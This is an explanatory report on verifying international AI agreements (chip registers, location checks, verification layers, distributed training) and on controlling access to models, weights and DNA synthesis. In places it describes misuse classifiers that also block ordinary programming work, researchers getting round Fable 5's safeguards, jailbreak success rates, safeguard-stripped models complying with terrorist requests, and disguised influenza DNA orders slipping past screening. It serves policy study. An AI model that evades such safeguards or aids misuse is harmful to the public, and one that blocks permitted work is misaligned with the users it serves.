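For sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to rely on paperwork and what people tell them. Even for large sites, satellite images show only a building with a heavy power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use as much electricity as a big data centre, to check that none has been converted into one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement, because a government could put a data centre underground or under water. However, building there would take more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

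### Registers and location checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. A violator might spread AI development over many ordinary-looking sites, but would still have to get the chips from the same few factories.

The simplest tracking system is a register. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of its clustered chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A single unlisted cluster would then be evidence of a violation, as with the missile declarations under New START. Inspectors would count the chips on site and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start almost immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

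Current law requires much less. A US executive order of October 2023 made developers report very large training runs and cloud companies report very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the United States or Britain has set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

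Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back at the speed of light, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips, after which another computer could answer from the chip's supposed location.

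Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. An optional check might help an honest owner find stolen chips, but a smuggler would leave it off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for export-controlled AI chips. Barnett argues that the checks must always be on, so that a chip stops working if it cannot prove its location. This mechanism would apply only to new chips. Owners of existing chips could decline the necessary software update, though Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security fixes that most people want.

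### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues put the total so far at between 100,000 and one million H100s, but do not explain how they reached those figures. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia had shipped only 2 to 2.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, so one million looks too high unless it includes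 other chips or later shipments. Even 100,000 H100s would fill one of the world's largest data centres.

Smuggled chips are a particular problem for verification because they don't appear in the sales records that investigators would use to find small clusters. Legal sales also spread hardware, including to governments that may later refuse inspections. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved customers in China. Barnett points out that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If 100,000 chips are enough for a banned training run, someone with that many untracked chips could carry one out even while inspectors monitor 20 million others.

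### Six ways to check what chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must establish what its chips are doing. A working paper by Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could do this. The owner of a data centre first declares its chips and the work they did. The verifier then checks four things: that the declared work really happened, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that nobody is hiding more chips elsewhere. The system is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a violator will choose whichever is easiest to fake.

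The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues do not claim their methods would catch anything smaller, and they think trying to do so would intrude on ordinary computer owners.

**On-chip features.** AI chips could themselves record how they are used. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model or output, and the verifier would compare the certificates with the owner's declarations. A limited version of these certificates is available as open-source software. A related feature, confidential computing, would let a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

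No one has yet built hardware that a hostile state could not break. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

**Network taps** are devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or between individual chips. The verifier would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. To protect trade secrets, both sides would inspect the devices in advance and limit how much information could leave the building. Taps between individual chips would be the strongest, but those connections are proprietary and sometimes packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. How to analyse the traffic was still an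 open research problem when Baker and colleagues wrote. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a related device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Analog sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier would also rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results matched. If the sensors recorded more time or electricity than the declared jobs should have used, the chips were probably doing something else as well. Researchers still have to develop tests for faked results and reliable models of how much power a given job needs. Manufacturers would have to supply tamper-proof enclosures and perhaps a sensor for each of several million chips.

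*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs. The users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, so the number of data centres that would be wrongly accused is unknown. Even if the accounts for a centre with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained.

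Under a whistleblower programme, employees would see their employer's declarations in confidence and report anything they knew to be false. The programme would need legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and regular in-person meetings so that an employer could not quietly keep staff away from the verifiers. This requires no new technology, and many people would know enough to report a false declaration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254.

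**Interviews.** Verifiers would question staff on a narrow list of agreed subjects and compare their answers with each other and with the declarations. Interviews are also ready to use, but they are less useful when staff are good at lying. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to gather evidence without the other side's consent. A government would compare this evidence with what its rival had declared. Powerful states already have these abilities, but other countries would often have to take their word for the findings, since an agency that shows its evidence may expose its source.

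Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. That seems right for the technical layers, but whistleblowing, interviews and human spying all fail together if a government uses a small, loyal team in a closed military facility. Automation could make such teams smaller. These three layers are probably the best available today against an ordinary company with hundreds of engineers. They also protect the technical layers, because the people who tamper with those layers could be exposed.

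Barnett, writing in 2026, says that the technical work is still at an early stage and has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it can withstand attack by a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Until then, governments could use cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow external one, which would be enough to deliver answers to users but too slow for conventional large-scale training. If the parties trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but the economy would lose everything the chips had been contributing.

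### A draft agreement with much lower limits

Scher and colleagues want to control far smaller clusters. They work for MIRI, as do Barnett and Thiergart's co-author. MIRI believes that building superintelligence under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so their draft agreement would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its main decisions.

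The draft limits depend on how much compute a training run uses. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take, assuming they run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance | 7 days to 2 years |
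| Over 10^24 | Banned | Over 2 years |

Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower cap, 10^23 operations. The limits are strict, given that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable. They would also restrict research on such algorithms so that the limits would not have to keep falling.

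Any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected at first. But because the limit is based on computing power rather than the number of chips, a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips already exceeds it. If the limit stayed fixed while chips improved, it would cover more and more small businesses and university laboratories.

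There is a large gap between this plan and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe. At the speed assumed in the table, 5,000 H100s running for three months perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 40 times the threshold for the draft's ban. They would reach that threshold in a little over two days, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours. Monthly inspections, as for plutonium, would be useless there, so the draft requires continuous monitoring on site. A sensor that missed 5% of the work would also be inadequate.

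The timetable also looks optimistic. The agreement's text gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix gives a more believable schedule: clusters of over 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, over 1,000 by day 10, over 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

### How many sites the rule would cover

Scher and colleagues do not say how many clusters their rule would cover, so the table gives a rough estimate. Nvidia had shipped perhaps 2.25 million H100s by the end of 2024. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold a year from there, the rate Epoch AI recently measured for chips, it would be about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Adding other chips and manufacturers might bring the total to 20 million. The table divides these among clusters of different sizes. The shares and average sizes are guesses, chosen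 to fit the finding that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Assumed share of chips | Assumed average size | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 50,000 | 320 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 12% | 3,000 | 800 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 300 | 3,300 |
| 16 to 100 | 2% | 40 | 10,000 |
| Under 16 (not covered) | 1% | – | – |

On these assumptions, the rule would cover about 14,500 clusters. This estimate depends mostly on the share of chips in the smallest clusters. If clusters of 16 to 100 chips held 0.5% of the chips, the rule would cover about 7,000 clusters, and if they held 5%, it would cover nearly 30,000. By comparison, safeguards inspectors work at about 1,300 nuclear sites, and around 5,000 chemical plants are open to inspection.

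Scher and colleagues propose reducing the number of sites to inspect by moving chips from clusters of under 1,000 into larger monitored buildings, where their owners could keep using them remotely. In this example, 140 buildings with 10,000 chips each would be enough. Inspectors would then have about 1,260 sites to watch, close to the number under nuclear safeguards, so routine inspection looks manageable. It would be harder to find the more than 13,000 small clusters and make sure that nobody assembles new ones.

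About 320 sites would hold 80% of the computing power, so a rule limited to clusters of over 10,000 chips would be far easier to enforce. Such a rule would suit an agreement between two governments about frontier training, but it would do little to control a fixed level of capability that a much smaller cluster can train or run.

### Training spread over many sites

Counting large sites works only if large training runs need them. Until recently they did, because the chips training a model had to exchange huge amounts of data over very fast connections. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the results. These methods can cut communication by up to a factor of 500.

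Kryś and colleagues separate two uses of these methods. In what they call distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, usually because no single place can supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5. Governments can still find the company and its buildings. In decentralised training, many people contribute computing power over the internet and no one has to be in charge. A fully decentralised network would have no operator to inspect and no single place to shut it down. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, although these models were weaker than others of the same size.

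Both weaken rules that depend on the size of a site. A developer could also split one job among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a small customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with dividing a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice it. Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of chips as a simple check, but this would also become less reliable as training needs less communication.

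Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggest that a determined, well-funded developer could afford to exceed current and proposed training limits using only sites too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply with model size.

Spreading the chips out increases the number needed because it makes them less efficient. Rahman therefore considers chip tracking one of the most effective measures, along with whistleblower programmes, ordinary police and intelligence work, and limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. Limiting memory restricts how large a model each site can hold. Barnett also considers requiring smaller clusters to register, which would make the system more intrusive, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Rahman expects competent violators to evade traffic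 monitoring. The draft agreement would restrict research on training methods that could evade its compute limits or let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Its technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, but companies and smaller groups have already published a good deal of it.

Kryś and colleagues are less worried about the near future than the MIRI researchers. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because any method that helps small groups also helps companies with more chips, and they think export controls will remain useful. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let hospitals or businesses contribute to a model without handing over private data.

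### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 ways it could become impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; states fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical change makes agreement harder |
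| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive and spread on its own |

The reversible pathways are mostly political, so a frightened government could reverse them. Those in the last row involve knowledge or copies of software, which no one can take back. The pathways also make each other worse. For example, if chips spread, better algorithms become more dangerous because they can run on more untracked hardware. "Catastrophically dangerous" here includes models that could help build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so.

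Barnett finds inference far harder to contain than training. Because a few chips can run a finished model, the authorities would have to monitor even the small clusters that the draft agreement does not cover. In the estimate above, clusters of under 16 H100-equivalents held 200,000 in total. If they averaged four each, monitoring them would add 50,000 places to the 14,500 already covered, not counting home computers.

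Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no one can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The developer could have moved a copy elsewhere before monitoring began. Inspectors would also have to judge what people were using the model for. Someone might use the same model on the same chips to help a student or to plan an attack, and the electricity use would look much the same. If the model could do AI research, running it might also produce better algorithms without any large training run.

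The draft agreement would leave existing models in use, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues made that judgement about the models of August 2025, and open-weight models have improved considerably since. If one of today's open-weight models can already give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the agreement would limit its successors but leave that model in use.

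### Doubts about controlling compute

Some critics think training compute is the wrong thing to regulate. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. Toner similarly objects to nonproliferation as a response to misuse, arguing that chip controls cannot stop a given capability from becoming cheap. Barnett largely accepts these facts but concludes that governments should begin sooner, since controls will get harder every year, and should restrict research as well as hardware.

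A serious problem for this plan is that monitoring hardware develops slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that counters built into chips would take at least five and a half years to become widespread. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would by then take about 2 × 10^23. The new chips would arrive in time to monitor the most advanced AI of the 2030s, but too late for most of the capabilities that are dangerous now. Scher and Thiergart reply that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. That is plausible for a few hundred large data centres, if governments agree to grant the access.

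Barnett also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early. A sceptic could answer that the same argument would have justified restrictions in any earlier year, and would justify them next year too. Barnett's argument is more persuasive for the modest steps Barnett proposes first, such as recording where chips are and developing ways to monitor them, than for stopping research. One of those steps, encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, would make tracking easier but increase the dependence on large companies that Kryś and colleagues hope decentralised training can reduce.

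Baker and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They think it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely at any fixed level of compute or capability, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Verification would instead cover the newest and largest models, so that governments could understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spread. This would be more achievable for inspectors, who would need to check only the sites they can find, but it would not cover older models, which anyone with a copy could still use.

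## Controlling access to models, weights and laboratory materials

Rules on chips can limit new models but do little about existing ones. However, most people use capable models through the developer's servers and don't have their own copies. Those who do have a copy often rent machines from a cloud company to run it. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code will probably have to order DNA. In each case, many users depend on a few suppliers, which can ask who a customer is, monitor what the customer does, and refuse service.

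### Developers that host their models

A developer that keeps its weights private handles every request on servers it controls. It can check a customer's identity before granting access, block dangerous requests as they arrive, and close the account of anyone it later catches misusing the model.

Identity checks are the simplest of these measures. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that organisations might have to verify themselves with a government identity document before using its most advanced future models through its programming interface. Such checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but they don't reveal what a customer intends, and a criminal may use a stolen identity or break into an honest customer's account.

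Developers block requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set them for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. The classifiers stop clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic added a wide safety margin, so they also stop many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, a user who tricks the classifiers slightly usually gets only harmless material, but the safeguards also block some of programmers' ordinary work.

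Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. Such monitoring may come too late to prevent all harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

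A developer can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first offered Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

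The law leaves most of these choices to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice suggests ways to do this. Neither law requires developers to check each customer's identity.

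The published results for Fable 5 are good but narrow. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of wording requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers work much better when the developer also monitors accounts, because a hundred blocked requests should draw attention.

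### How often models refuse to help terrorists

Safeguards vary widely between developers. In 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each prompt had three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to come from a researcher. Testers asked each question once and did not try to get round refusals.

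About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. The models fully refused 57% of requests and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, with the same technical content, raised the share of answered requests from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection.

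Tech Against Terrorism treats these figures as a lower bound, because a real user would rephrase the question or keep asking. That is reasonable for refusals, but a helpful answer is far from a successful attack, and most of the terrorism in the benchmark would fall far short of a catastrophe. The comparison between open and closed models is also weak, because the sample includes only four closed models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, which suggests that a developer's effort matters as much as its release policy while the safeguards are in place.

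### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls to both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could be given access to the models.

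The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not mention. A payment card or an internet address doesn't show a person's citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

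On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, but the two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

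Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its leading models. If that is right, the ability described in the Amazon report was still publicly available after Fable 5 was withdrawn. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier against this one technique and promised closer cooperation, which also suggests that the problem was a narrow technical one. That evidence doesn't rule out a worry that someone would find a broader technique next.

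Politics may have influenced the new controls. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing the company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

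The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law clearly applies to sending technology abroad, but a user of a hosted model receives only answers, and the weights stay on the company's servers. Under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests legislators thought existing law fell short. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

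The episode showed that a government can remove a hosted model from worldwide use within hours. It also showed that nationality is a poor measure of danger. Under the order, an American criminal could in principle have kept access, but foreign engineers at Anthropic could not, even though some of them might have helped to repair the safeguards.

### The American release framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set up a voluntary process by executive order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work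 with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The framework therefore places no legal obligations on developers that stay out. According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers that take part must limit their own employees' access to the model during the review, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The sources said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term.

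Nobody outside the process can check these details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reported that in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but it is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret.

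Critics argue that the system is voluntary in name only. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners, and OpenAI complied. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that Axios reported official clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But a company has a strong reason to agree to such requests when it has just seen a competitor lose its two best products.

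The executive order's test covers only cyber abilities, so it would not identify a model that is especially helpful in biology. The framework also leaves out open models, and Axios' sources said that it explicitly does not restrict them after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering extending it to open models. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

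The quality of the reviews will depend on the reviewers' independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, an independent division, to report informally to one of its own offices.

### Cloud companies and their customers

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Similar rules for cloud companies would make them identify anyone who rents a large number of AI chips and report very large computing jobs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It still had not completed them a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train AI models for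 weapons of mass destruction or for Chinese military intelligence.

A company that knows nothing about its customer's plans therefore has little to report. The uncertainty about remote access also leaves a gap in the chip controls, because a Chinese company may be able to rent chips abroad that it cannot buy at home. The June letter could change this. Mayer Brown points out that if giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, giving access to many other cloud services could be one too. The government would then have authority over far more customers than it could review one by one.

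There is little public evidence on how well cloud companies' checks work. Their usefulness depends on the size of the job. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so the size of the bill should draw a supplier's attention, although a customer can divide the work among several suppliers. Running a finished model takes much less computing power. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost about $17,500 a month, an ordinary bill for a small software company. Running at half speed in a low-precision format, they would perform about 2 × 10^22 operations that month. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, the general figure in the 2023 order, would be more than 4,000 times too high to catch this use.

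The cloud company usually doesn't know what such a customer asks the model, and business customers pay for that privacy. Companies that run open-weight models for others as a service do receive the requests, so they could filter them and close accounts much as Anthropic does. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after the weights are public if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting services are a plausible chokepoint, since the largest open-weight models are too big for most people's own machines. But a determined user could rent bare machines instead, or use a service in a country with laxer rules.

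### After the weights are public

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it controlled every copy in use. If it had published the weights, the June letter would only have stopped further downloads from its own site. People who already had the files could have kept using them and passed them on. Anthropic could not have seen their requests, closed their accounts or made them install better safeguards.

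Licence terms are a poor substitute for controlling access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade military use. Users can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model, and may weaken them by accident when adapting it for harmless work. The terrorism benchmark included two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

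A developer might instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to unlock. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried this with the model it released in October 2026. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%. According to Raschka, the weights became public on 4 November.

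The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that understands how software works can often work out how it breaks, and a developer cannot remove that understanding without ruining the product. One test can't show whether the missing material matters more in a real attack. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the material with further training.

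Removing data may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew far less about such threats and kept their general abilities. They also resisted relearning the material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt. Today's leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger and may be able to infer more from the data that remains after filtering.

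### Tiered release and the case for openness

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release instead of a simple choice between open and closed, with a developer giving wider access only as evidence accumulates that the risks are manageable. A developer might first host the model, then share the weights with vetted laboratories, and publish them only after independent tests. The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it, whereas it can still publish a safe model after withholding it for a few months. On this view, publishing weights should require stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model through a website.

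The proposal depends on every capable developer following it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company may release what another considers too dangerous. The strongest open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, and most of them come from China. Strict American rules would therefore delay the spread of a capability only until a foreign developer published a similar model.

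Supporters of openness point out that anyone can study an open-weight model, adapt it to a neglected language or run it on private medical records without sending them to another company. GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Özcan and colleagues also cite estimates that open science and open-source software have large economic value, but acknowledge that direct evidence for open-weight models is limited.

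The June episode strengthened the argument about dependence on foreign suppliers. A letter from one American department cut off hospitals, companies and governments worldwide that relied on Fable 5, without warning or right of appeal. A supplier cannot withdraw a downloaded model this way. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a warning from five Democratic senators that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese or other foreign models. If those models are open-weight, American restrictions would reduce monitoring, because suppliers can monitor the use of models they host but nobody can monitor the use of downloaded ones.

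Control over access also gives power to whoever holds it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one party's campaign early access to the best model and denies it to the other, or who delays a company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to write the rules and courts to review each decision. Anthropic similarly supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law.

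Publishing weights only partly addresses this concern. It prevents a monopoly on a given level of ability, but whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies and may have a better unreleased model.

The case for tiered release is strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet offers. Once an equally dangerous model can be downloaded, withholding the next one protects people much less but inconveniences its honest users just as much. Developers would therefore have to compare each new model with those already available to download, and repeat the comparison every few months.

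### Makers of synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA online by submitting a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and posts it to them. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered this way, for about $100,000. An AI model can explain such work but cannot supply the DNA, so the supplier still has a chance to refuse the order.

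Suppliers of synthetic genes screen orders in two ways. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person at a legitimate institution and has a reason to want the material. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both. The group estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

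The rules on screening DNA orders are weaker than the industry's own practice. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not bind suppliers with no federally funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and American senators introduced a bill with the same aim early in 2026.

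Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of nucleic acid orders. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024) describes one test by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT. With the FBI's approval, they disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the pieces. Many of these suppliers said they screened their orders, so a promise to screen evidently isn't enough, and regulators would need to send test orders regularly.

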